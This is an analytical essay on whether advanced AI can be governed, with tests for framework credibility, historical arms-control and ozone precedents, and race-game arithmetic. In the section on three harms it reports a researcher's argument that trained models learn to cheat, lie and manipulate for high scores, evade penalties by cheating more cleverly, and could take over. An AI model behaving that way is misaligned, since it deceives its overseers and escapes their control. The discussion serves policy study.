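# Whether advanced AI can be governed, and how to act responsibly while it is not

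## Advanced AI, its risks and what would count as a solution

AI governance is the effort to control, through rules and institutions, how companies and states develop and use artificial intelligence. Much of the field deals with familiar regulatory issues such as privacy, discrimination and copyright. The most capable systems pose a harder problem, because some of the people who build them believe that a serious failure could threaten humanity. Nobody has yet shown whether any set of rules could govern such systems, and developers, officials and citizens have to act in the meantime.

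### Frontier AI and the companies that build it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that build them. Most of the leading American developers have signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies present when officials met the signatories on 3 December 2026. Nvidia mainly supplies the chips. Chinese companies build similar AI systems.

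A developer makes such a system by training it. A very large program works through text, images and practice tasks, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers, the weights, until the output scores well. No engineer writes the resulting behaviour by hand. Training requires compute, the chips and computing time used to train and run AI. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, gives the rough scale of the hardware. Training a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips), while a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. The weights of the top openly published models take up around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, so a trained model is easy to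 copy and hide even though training it is a large and visible industrial undertaking.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The physicist Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, sets a slightly lower standard, performance far better than that of "an intelligent human being". He sensibly limits the comparison to tasks where "better" is reasonably well defined and humans are not already near the best possible performance, as they are at noughts and crosses. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called it conceivable that within ten years, more than a third of which have now passed, AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations of the day.

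### Three harms

Misuse, the simplest harm to describe, occurs when a person or group directs an AI system to do damage and it does. Nielsen calls the extreme case a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy procedure by which a small group with ordinary education and means could do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of such a recipe today. Nielsen thinks existing institutions are likely to let one be discovered eventually and that superintelligence would make this happen sooner, though he presents this as an opinion and doesn't argue it in detail. The evidence is firmer in computer security. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, says his company's model Claude Mythos Preview has proved the cyber risk real, and he expects that biological risks may soon follow (Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*). He has unusually good access to the model, but also a commercial reason to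 describe it as powerful.

Loss of control, by contrast, does not require anyone to intend harm. It can arise from misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent one of the standard training methods and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, explained how this can happen in his Hinton Lectures of November 2026. Training rewards high scores, so it tends to produce models that seek high scores, including by cheating, lying and manipulating people. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano fears that this could end in a takeover, in which AI systems with their own goals direct events as humans do now, and a person could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He puts the chance at about 50% on the fastest and easiest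 path of development, but concedes that he did not derive the figure from a quantitative model. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that many premises of such arguments remain hotly contested, and most of those who are worried still expect the extreme dangers in a few years rather than a few months.

Power can become concentrated without a malicious outsider or a faulty AI system. Amodei gives the example of a fully automated drone army. A government that wants to entrench itself unlawfully needs soldiers to carry out its orders, and some trained professionals would object, whereas automated drones might carry them out. He also describes surveillance systems that could infer the most private details of every citizen's life from information already widely available, which civil liberties law did not anticipate.

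Reducing one of these harms can make another worse. A technique that made AI perfectly obedient would remove the danger of misalignment, but it would also give a dictator the tool that Amodei describes. Nielsen argues that the fundamental issue is how much power a system confers, and that it matters less whether the system has an operator or operates itself. That seems right but incomplete, because the remedies differ: a better training method may prevent a rogue system but can do little about a ruler who has an obedient one.

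### The levels at which people can govern AI

A governance framework is a set of rules and the institutions that monitor and enforce compliance. Companies, states or treaty bodies can run one, and less formal norms can support or partly replace it.

At the level of company policy, a developer writes its own safety rules, tests its own models and decides which outsiders get access. In the autumn of 2026, for example, Anthropic let the non-profit evaluator METR examine its research for 11 weeks. The terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information and let METR disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. The reason is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it.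 Company policy also includes voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law enforces. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord with the White House is voluntary, so it counts as company policy despite the government's part in it.

National and state laws can compel unwilling companies to comply. Amodei names three American examples that Anthropic supported: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. He describes all of them as transparency legislation, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Disclosure alone does not give officials the power to keep a dangerous model off the market, and Amodei now wants a federal law that would.

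The case for international agreement is that a country's laws apply only within its borders, and a state that slows its own developers risks falling behind its rivals. Barnett considers a regime in which states prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track every new chip from the factory. They would also restrict research that undermines the limit, and each state would let its rivals verify that it complies. Barnett argues that even governments that only wanted to slow or steer AI would need largely the same mechanisms.

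Professional and public norms operate without a statute or a treaty. METR takes no payment for evaluating companies, though it does accept access and computing credits from them (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Nielsen observes that researchers who study catastrophic risks tend to withhold detailed scenarios for fear of helping somebody carry one out. Amodei thinks public hostility to new data centres has become an outlet for wider economic anxiety about AI. Norms can spread faster than legislation, but a developer that ignores them risks only its reputation and perhaps the loss of some staff.

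### Two meanings of "solution"

Writers in this debate use "solution" in a strong or a weak sense and seldom say which they mean. In the strong sense, a solution reliably prevents catastrophe, whoever builds the system. In the weak sense, it keeps the risk tolerable and errors correctable. Aviation has a solution only in the weak sense. Aircraft still crash, but investigators then look for the cause, and regulators can ground all aircraft of that type.

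An essay in the magazine Persuasion that calls for a global moratorium on superintelligence shows why some people insist on the strong meaning. Even if one scientist learned how to control such a system, nothing would prevent another company or country from building an uncontrolled one. The essay argues that inspectors could monitor and enforce an international ban, because advanced AI depends on a large industrial process that leaves traces.

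In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann took the opposite view of technology in general. In an essay that Nielsen quotes at length, he called it unreasonable to expect a cure-all and wrote that "the only safety possible is relative", a matter of day-to-day judgement. He was rejecting a solution in the strong sense and recommending one in the weak sense, not despairing of governance. Amodei sounds far more hopeful, but his view of what a solution could be is similar, since he wants AI regulated like aircraft, cars and drugs.

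Even when the terms are clear, some disagreement remains, mostly about whether errors will stay correctable. Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and classes five of them as almost impossible to reverse, including the training of a catastrophically dangerous model and its release. A government that deleted such a model could probably never prove to its rivals that no copy survived. If Barnett is right, the weak kind of solution works only up to a certain point, after which errors can't be corrected and only prevention would have been enough. Amodei accepts that the most powerful systems may come to resemble weaponizable nuclear materials more than aeroplanes, but he would still write rules for the dangers emerging today and lay the foundations for stricter ones. Barnett, by contrast, advises governments to act early because they may not recognise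 the point of no return when they reach it.

### Three answers to the question of feasibility

Amodei thinks a solution is possible and within reach. His model is the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates air safety in the United States. Qualified third parties would test every AI model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The rules would also apply to his own company, Anthropic, which counts somewhat in the proposal's favour, although large companies can often bear the cost of regulation more easily than small ones. Amodei also worries that governments' early steps are at least a year behind the technology.

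Others believe a solution is possible but will not arrive in time. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, written in November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz says he has seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if somebody builds it in 2027. This is compatible with the claim in Persuasion that states could enforce a ban, because that claim is about stopping anyone from building superintelligence, while Mowshowitz is asking whether people could cope with it once it existed. He puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under one half, and he accepts that companies or governments may still act together to slow development.

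The answer that no solution is possible has a more theoretical basis. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, argues that theories of governance have always assumed that governors and governed have comparable minds. A court can examine a company's excuses, for example, because judges are about as clever as executives. Rost contends that the theories depend on this assumption, so ordinary ideas of accountability and legitimacy may fail where one party is vastly more capable than the other. The argument applies only to governing superintelligence or being governed by it, and leaves open whether humans could govern the human-run companies trying to build it.

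### Why time matters

The choice between these answers depends heavily on how fast the technology is moving. The best recent evidence is METR's finding, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved on a combined index of standard tests at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

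OpenAI's own measurements point the same way. *Research acceleration*, an OpenAI update from November 2026, estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents could complete alone rose from 23% to 46% between March and October, though it adds that humans remain central to the work. Naam is more sceptical. Using similar data, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that the length of real task OpenAI's agents can finish 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than well-known forecasts imply. This does not refute METR's finding, because Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail. But it does suggest that gains on tidy tests overstate gains in messy work.

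Time matters even if Naam is right, because training methods keep getting more efficient and Congress, by Amodei's account, can take several years to act. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training a model takes 100,000 GPUs today, training an equally capable one in the same amount of time would take about 11,000 GPUs two years later at the slow end of that range, and fewer than 30 at the fast end. Inspectors could find the larger cluster fairly easily but might never find the smaller one.

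The uncertainty leaves two separate tasks. The first is to judge whether existing and proposed governance frameworks would change what developers do when complying is against their interests. The tests are coverage, observation, enforcement, incentives to join and stay, speed, and legitimacy. The second is to work out how developers, employees, officials and citizens should act while they have no framework they can rely on.

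## How to test whether a governance framework is credible

A governance framework is credible only if it still works when developers would rather not comply. Outsiders get evidence of this when a developer delays a profitable model or hands over information it wants to keep, but not when it follows a rule it would have followed anyway.

Each of the six tests covers one of the main ways a framework can fall short. An authority can't punish a breach that nobody detects or a company that the rules don't cover, so a very good result on one test can't make up for complete failure on another. The tests measure only whether a framework works as its designers intended, so one with badly chosen rules could still pass.

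### The six tests

The test of coverage is whether the rules bind everyone who could cause the harm in question. A framework fails this test when the dangerous activity moves to a company or country outside the rules, or when developers design products that fall just outside a legal definition. The political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then led the company Inflection AI, argue in *The AI power paradox* (2023) that AI governance is only as good as the worst-governed country, company or technology, because a single dangerous model could do untold damage. They contrast this with climate change, where every country's efforts add to a total. Their claim is strongest for models that anyone can copy and weaker for training runs that only a few companies can afford, since binding those few may be enough for some years.

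Observation means that an overseer can see a breach in time to act. The usual method is verification, in which an outside party checks that a developer or state is doing what it promised. Nuclear inspectors distinguish between whether a declaration is correct (everything in it is true) and whether it is complete (it leaves nothing out), as in an interview on inspections in Iraq from PNNL, a US government laboratory. A developer could publish accurate safety tests for three models while hiding a fourth, and checking those three would not reveal it. An overseer therefore also needs ways to look for things that nobody has reported. Where observation fails, overseers learn of breaches through leaks, defectors or accidents, if at all.

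Verification is rare in arms agreements that don't cover nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements that require it, but only two other major arms agreements since the Second World War, one on chemical weapons and one, now abandoned, on conventional forces in Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain part of the reason. Inspections thorough enough to reassure one side may reveal so much about the other side that they endanger it. Companies have a similar commercial worry, as when Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because it might help competitors.

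A framework passes the test of enforcement if the offender loses more from a breach than it gains. Failure is easy to recognise when overseers find breaches and no consequences follow, or when a company keeps paying fines without changing its behaviour. It is harder to recognise in advance, so the test needs some arithmetic (below).

Enforcement works on actors already bound by the rules, but a treaty binds only states that agree to it, and most treaties let them leave. So a framework also needs incentives to join and stay. Each party must expect to do better inside than outside, and must still expect this once the obligations become burdensome. Abstentions and withdrawals are the clearest signs of failure, and a long list of members can be misleading if the treaty requires little of them. National law does not need companies' consent, though a company can threaten to move abroad or lobby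 for repeal. The race between developers makes this test harder for AI frameworks to pass, because a party that joins early may fear giving the lead to those who stay out.

In a credible framework, rule-makers must be able to change the rules about as fast as the technology changes, and overseers must be able to act on a breach before the damage is done. If a framework is too slow, its definitions describe last year's systems, or its investigations end after the product has left the market. Bremmer and Suleyman complained in 2023 that the EU's AI Act would not apply in full until 2026, by which time they expected models to have advanced beyond recognition. Legislators can make a framework faster by setting the aims in law and letting a regulator adjust the details, although this moves decisions away from elected officials.

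That last problem is one of legitimacy, which means that the public and those who must obey accept an authority's right to make the rules. Inspectors can't check everything, so any framework relies on a good deal of willing obedience. Without legitimacy, people excuse evasion and new governments repeal their predecessors' rules. Companies can also damage legitimacy by gaining so much influence over a regulator that it serves them instead of the public.

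### When a penalty deters

The condition for enforcement comes from the economics of crime and takes one line of algebra. Suppose that a breach is worth G to a company, and that the authority imposes a penalty F with probability p. The company keeps its gain either way, so the expected result of the breach is

(1 − p) × G + p × (G − F) = G − pF.

The breach pays whenever G is larger than pF. A penalty therefore deters only gains smaller than p times F.

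The EU's AI Act caps most fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the largest such fine would be $1.2 billion. If the chance of receiving that fine is 30%, the expected cost of a breach is $360 million, which is 0.9% of turnover, or a little over three days' sales. A breach would be profitable on average if it earned the company more than that.

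The 30% is an assumption, though not an especially pessimistic one. An authority has to detect the breach, bring a case and win any appeal. If the chances of these steps are 60%, 70% and 70%, the chance of completing all three is about 29%. To deter the $500 million breach, the authority would have to raise the overall chance of a sanction to about 42%, or lawmakers would have to raise the fine to about $1.67 billion, just over 4% of turnover. Confiscating the gain also helps, because the company then keeps G only if it escapes punishment. The breach then pays only if G is larger than pF/(1 − p), which is about $514 million here.

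The sum leaves out several costs that may matter more than the fine. A regulator might order the company to withdraw a model from sale. If that market brings in $10 billion a year, even a 5% chance of losing it for a year means an expected loss of $500 million in sales, though the loss of profit would be smaller. A breach can also damage the company's reputation, causing customers and staff to leave or insurers to refuse cover. In *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen class insurance requirements as soft law, meaning norms and standards that can't be enforced like a statute or treaty. They argue that soft law can carry its own penalties and prepare the way for treaties. Many companies also obey the law without calculating whether a breach would pay.

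Other omissions make the calculation too favourable to the regulator. The 3% is a maximum, so the actual fine may be far lower. It may also arrive years after the gain. If the authority bases it on last year's turnover, a company that doubles its sales every year is fined on only half its current sales.

Some gains also have no obvious upper limit. An expected cost of $360 million will not deter a developer who believes that the first company to build superintelligence will dominate the economy, and it is irrelevant to a state that wants military superiority. If the breach caused a catastrophe, there might be no authority left to collect the fine. For harms of that kind, an authority has to stop the breach before it happens, so observation and speed matter more than the size of the penalty.

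### Bremmer and Suleyman's five criteria

*Building Blocks for AI Governance* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) proposed that AI governance should be precautionary, agile, inclusive, impermeable and targeted. This list overlaps with the six tests but has a different purpose, which is to advise on what rules and institutions to build.

Agility is much the same as speed. Impermeability is a demanding form of coverage that extends to every country and the whole supply chain, from chip manufacturing to the final user. The two writers would secure it by making the framework easy to join and hard to leave, so it also involves enforcement and incentives. They ask for a framework with no gaps, which fits the strong sense of "solution". In the weak sense, a framework with some gaps could still be worth having if nobody could do irreparable damage through them.

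Inclusiveness could either help or harm a framework's legitimacy. Bremmer and Suleyman want technology companies to sign international agreements because, they argue, governments neither understand nor control AI. They recognise that companies may capture their regulators, and would leave states with a final veto. But Suleyman was running one of the companies that might have gained a seat. They name the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group of companies, charities and researchers, as an example of a good mixed forum. Wallach and colleagues think that leading corporations largely control it, and that it has made little progress beyond verbal support for international governance. If they are right, its broad membership has not made it a credible framework.

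Precaution and targeting have no counterpart among the six tests because they concern what the rules should require. A precautionary rule requires the developer to prove that a system is reasonably safe before harm occurs. Targeting means using different tools for different risks. Both ideas are sensible, but a government could adopt them in full without changing any developer's behaviour. The two writers do not list observation and enforcement as separate criteria, although they want auditors to have direct access to the most important models and call voluntary pledges no substitute for binding law. Each deserves its own test because a framework can fail through weak observation or weak enforcement alone.

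The two writers also consider nuclear arms control a poor model, because AI systems are far easier to copy than bombs and because private companies control them. Both points are true, but earlier agreements are still some of the best evidence about what happens when states try to restrain a technology that some of them want. We can use the tests to identify why four of these agreements failed or succeeded.

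### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed conditions under which it would give them up. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), describes an international authority that would own or manage all atomic activities dangerous to world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Once this system of control was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

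Under Baruch's plan, only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, so an inspector who found anyone else running one would not have to work out what it was for. Baruch called such a discovery an "unambiguous danger signal". He also wanted swift penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, because a state that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, and perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

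The plan never came into force, so inspectors never had anything to check. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a rival plan. Every state would destroy its atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect and punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that the commission adopted the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The abstentions amounted to a refusal, and the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

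The plan had strong enforcement on paper, but it gave the Soviet Union too little incentive to join. Baruch wanted control to arrive in stages, beginning with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining chips: its secrecy about its scientific progress, and American ignorance of its uranium and thorium. Washington, he said, was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue negotiating. The need for observation made the problem worse. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine inspections that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to the Soviet leaders like a threat to their survival.

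Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto instead. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called his proposal to abolish it "unrealistic". Critics at home thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by war, whatever the Security Council's voting rules. Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the negotiations carefully without necessarily believing that agreement was possible or even desirable.

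Zaidi and Dafoe warn against reading too much into a single case. Some differences make AI harder to control than nuclear weapons were in 1946. States controlled nuclear technology then, and Hiroshima had shown everyone what it could do. A nuclear power also gains little from more bombs once it has enough to survive an attack and retaliate, whereas nobody can yet see a level at which more capable AI would stop being useful. Another difference may make agreement on AI easier. Only one side had the bomb in 1946, while the United States and China are much closer to equality in AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that equality of power would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find.

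### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Iraq

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had a more modest aim and offered a better bargain. The five states that had already tested nuclear weapons kept them but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members gave up the right to build them and received access to civilian nuclear technology. They also accepted safeguards, under which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

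Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and later ran a secret weapons programme for a decade. IAEA inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year, but the facilities they saw took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to Thorne (1992) in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*. In *Timeline Iraq*, Baute (2004), who directed the IAEA's Iraq office, blames the whole international community's assumption that members would keep their promises. Governments therefore asked the agency to verify only the material and installations that each state declared. The inspectors checked whether what Iraq declared was correct, but had no good way to find out whether it had declared everything.

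The programme came to light because Iraq lost a war over Kuwait. In April 1991 the Security Council made full disclosure and inspection part of the ceasefire. Iraq first denied having any material usable in weapons. Inspectors noticed that the electrical supply at Tarmiya, supposedly a transformer factory, was far too large for one. Intelligence photographs then showed Iraqis digging up disc-shaped objects near Tuwaitha. These turned out to be magnets for enriching uranium (concentrating the form that bombs need). When guards refused to let a team into a military camp, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by another exit. Two of their colleagues chased it by car and found nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the equipment. On 7 July Iraq admitted to an enrichment programme and declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported.

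This outcome depended on observation, which was weak at first and strong later. Baute judges that inspectors can give an accurate picture if they are technically strong and politically independent, other governments give them information, and the inspected state does what they ask. The last condition depends on the state under suspicion, and Iraq met it only under ceasefire terms that few governments would accept voluntarily. But the method worked. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and investigators after the invasion found nothing to contradict this.

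Repairing the general system took longer. The IAEA began to examine the weakness in 1991, and the resulting Additional Protocol, under which states give inspectors more information and wider access, came in May 1997. Six years is slow by the standards of AI. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *IAEA Additional Protocol* also points out that the protocol is voluntary, so a state with something to hide can decline it.

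The treaty has done much better on membership than the Baruch Plan did, and South Africa gave up its weapons and joined. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three acquired nuclear weapons, though Israel has not admitted it. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

Advanced chips are AI's nearest equivalent to uranium, since they are also physical and hard to produce. The comparison fails once a model is trained, because the model is easy to copy. The nuclear bargain would also be harder to repeat for AI. Most countries could do without nuclear weapons at little economic cost, but a treaty that reserved the most capable AI for a few states would leave the rest dependent on them for a technology of great commercial value.

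### The Biological Weapons Convention

Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, states promised never to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins for use as weapons, but they created no inspectorate. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as civilian. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

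*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) attributes this failure to the lack of a formal verification protocol, which allowed non-compliance and undermined later efforts to strengthen the convention. That seems right, though enforcement was just as weak. In the formula, the chance of a sanction was close to zero, so the size of the penalty made no difference. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol on inspections, partly because it feared they would expose its companies' proprietary information.

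The convention looks strong on other tests. Nearly every state has joined, and almost nobody defends biological weapons in public. But a state that cheated lost nothing by joining, and may even have gained by reassuring its rivals. Wide membership and a respected norm are therefore weak evidence of credibility unless somebody checks compliance. The norm may have restrained other governments that would otherwise have built such weapons, though this is hard to establish.

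This precedent is uncomfortably close to AI in that the same equipment can serve a vaccine factory or a weapons programme, just as the same model can find security flaws to repair them or to exploit them. In both fields, commercial secrecy gives companies a reason to resist inspectors. The analogy fits finished models better than frontier training, which is much harder to hide than a germ laboratory.

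### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the clearest success of the four. Its members originally agreed to halve their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by about the end of the century. These chemicals, used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer. Members later agreed to phase them out completely and added many other substances to the treaty. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and production of the controlled ozone-destroying chemicals has fallen by about 99%. Scientists expect most of the ozone layer to recover by around the middle of this century.

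The incentives to join were unusually good. Members agreed to stop trading in the chemicals with countries outside the protocol, so a country that stayed out risked losing both suppliers and customers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them pay. Substitutes were also becoming available, and chemical companies such as DuPont could expect to make money by selling them. The substitutes reduced G, the gain from breaking the rules, so enforcement depended less on a large pF.

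The drafters also included a faster way to tighten the rules. If members fail to reach consensus, they can tighten the timetable for a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds all of them without a new round of ratification. They still have to ratify the addition of new chemicals.

The formal rules for observation were weaker. Governments report their own production and trade each year, and no international inspectorate visits factories without warning. Atmospheric measurements provided a check that no government could falsify. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, although reported production was close to zero. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

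Some of this could carry over to AI. Governments could deny outsiders chips or market access, and they could let a technical body tighten thresholds by vote. Finding substitutes would be harder. A refrigerator works about as well with another gas, but a developer that gives up a more capable model gives up what it was trying to sell. Specialised systems might replace general ones for some purposes, such as drug research, but not for a company or state whose aim is general superiority. Violations would also be harder to find. CFCs from a hidden factory spread through the world's atmosphere, and a monitoring station on another continent can detect them, but a model running on a private server may leave no trace that an outsider could measure.

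## Arguments that no governance solution is possible

The Montreal Protocol shows that states can give up a profitable technology, but several writers have argued that advanced AI is different and that any framework for it will fail. To prove this, they would have to rule out every possible framework, not only those already tried, and few claim to have done so. Their arguments are still useful because each identifies a condition that a credible framework would have to meet.

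### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described a double bind in the control of technology around 1980, and an essay on AI governance in Just Security applies it to AI. It has two premises:

- While a technology is new, it is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify slowing it down.
- By the time the harms are clear, control has become costly and slow.

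A government therefore never has good knowledge and inexpensive control at the same time, but it can still choose control when it is expensive. Governments phased out CFCs after industry had relied on them for decades. The Just Security essay gives a harsher example from the technology industry. Between 2020 and 2023, China broke up some of its largest technology companies, splitting Alibaba into six, at a cost of trillions of dollars in share value. According to the essay, Washington and Brussels would be unlikely to accept such losses, but they could choose to.

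The premise about early ignorance is also too strong. Developers and officials can discover some harms by testing a model before release, and they can agree in advance how to respond to any they find. Tests are much less useful for harms that appear only when millions of people use a system, such as effects on employment or politics.

AI does make the dilemma worse in one respect, because knowledge and control have both moved to private companies. According to the same essay, universities released most machine-learning models in 2014, but by 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant ones. The share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from about 20% two decades ago to around 70% when the essay appeared. In 2021 Google spent about $1.5 billion on its DeepMind laboratory, as much as the US government allocated to all non-defence academic research on AI. So the people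 best placed to notice a harm early often work for companies that would lose money if governments acted on it.

Collingridge did not conclude that control was hopeless. He advised governments to spend less effort on predicting harms and more on keeping decisions flexible or reversible. The essay objects that this may mean acting too late. That risk depends on the decision. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Collingridge's advice therefore works for hosted models and implies great caution about releasing weights. For the steps that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse, correction would come too late, rather than being merely "costly and slow".

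### The race between developers

Even when governments know enough to regulate AI, they may hesitate because they fear that strict rules would drive research to other countries. Companies similarly fear that caution would put them behind their rivals. The argument from competition depends on three assumptions: the first team to build very powerful AI will take most of the benefits, a team can go faster by neglecting safety, and no team can rely on the others to hold back. If all three hold, each team will neglect safety, and any agreement to be careful will collapse.

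In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model this mathematically. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the first AI, and its safety level is the probability that the AI causes no disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it is equally happy for a rival to succeed, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The researchers then look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

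They find that more teams and more enmity can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. To their surprise, they also find that the danger rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities. To see how this can happen, suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by 0.1 and that enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses safety level S, its closest rival can overtake it by choosing a level just below S − 0.1. Overtaking gives the rival a chance of about S − 0.1 of an outcome worth 1, while accepting defeat gives it a chance of S of an outcome worth 0.5. The rival accepts defeat only if 0.5 × S is at least S − 0.1, which means that S can be no higher than 0.2. The leader therefore runs an 80% risk of disaster to stay ahead, whereas with a lead of 0.5 it could have been completely safe.

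This is a problem for the test of observation, because inspectors who revealed that two companies had similar capabilities might make both more reckless. But teams in the model choose their safety levels without being able to offer to be careful if their rivals are. Inspectors who reported on precautions rather than capabilities would make such bargains possible.

*AI race*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the model applies to any technology that gives the first team a disproportionate share of the benefits and that teams can develop faster by relaxing their precautions. Applying it to AI requires caution, because its conclusions depend on whether AI fits that description. If a company that finished six months behind the winner could still earn almost as much, it would have much less reason to relax its precautions.

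### A race between two developers

A simpler case shows what the result depends on. Two developers compete for a prize of 100, which the winner receives only if there is no disaster. If both are careful, each wins half the time and no disaster occurs. If one skips safeguards, it wins 80% of the time, but there is a 20% chance of disaster. If both skip them, their chances of winning are equal again and the chance of disaster is 40%. If there is a disaster, each developer loses L, whoever caused it.

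The expected results are:

- Both careful: each gets 0.5 × 100 = 50.
- One skips: it gets 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.2L = 64 − 0.2L, and the careful developer gets 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.2L = 16 − 0.2L.
- Both skip: each gets 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 − 0.4L = 30 − 0.4L.

If the rival is careful, skipping safeguards changes a developer's result from 50 to 64 − 0.2L. If the rival skips them, the developer's result changes from 16 − 0.2L to 30 − 0.4L. Either way, the developer gains 14 − 0.2L, so skipping improves its result exactly when L is below 70.

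| A developer's expected result | L = 40 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 50 | 50 |
| It skips safeguards and its rival is careful | 56 | 44 |
| It is careful and its rival skips safeguards | 8 | −4 |
| Both skip safeguards | 14 | −10 |

When L is 40, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Both skip safeguards and end up with 14, although they could have had 50. When L is 100, each prefers to be careful even if the other is not, and the race to cut corners stops without a treaty or a regulator.

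The outcome depends on what the developers believe about the danger, because neither knows the true figures. If one of them thinks the risks are half as large, 10% if one developer skips safeguards and 20% if both do, it will skip them whenever L is below 220. If L is 100, a developer who accepts the original figures will be careful while its more optimistic rival skips safeguards. One optimistic developer is enough to put everyone at risk, and good public evidence about the danger could partly substitute for regulation.

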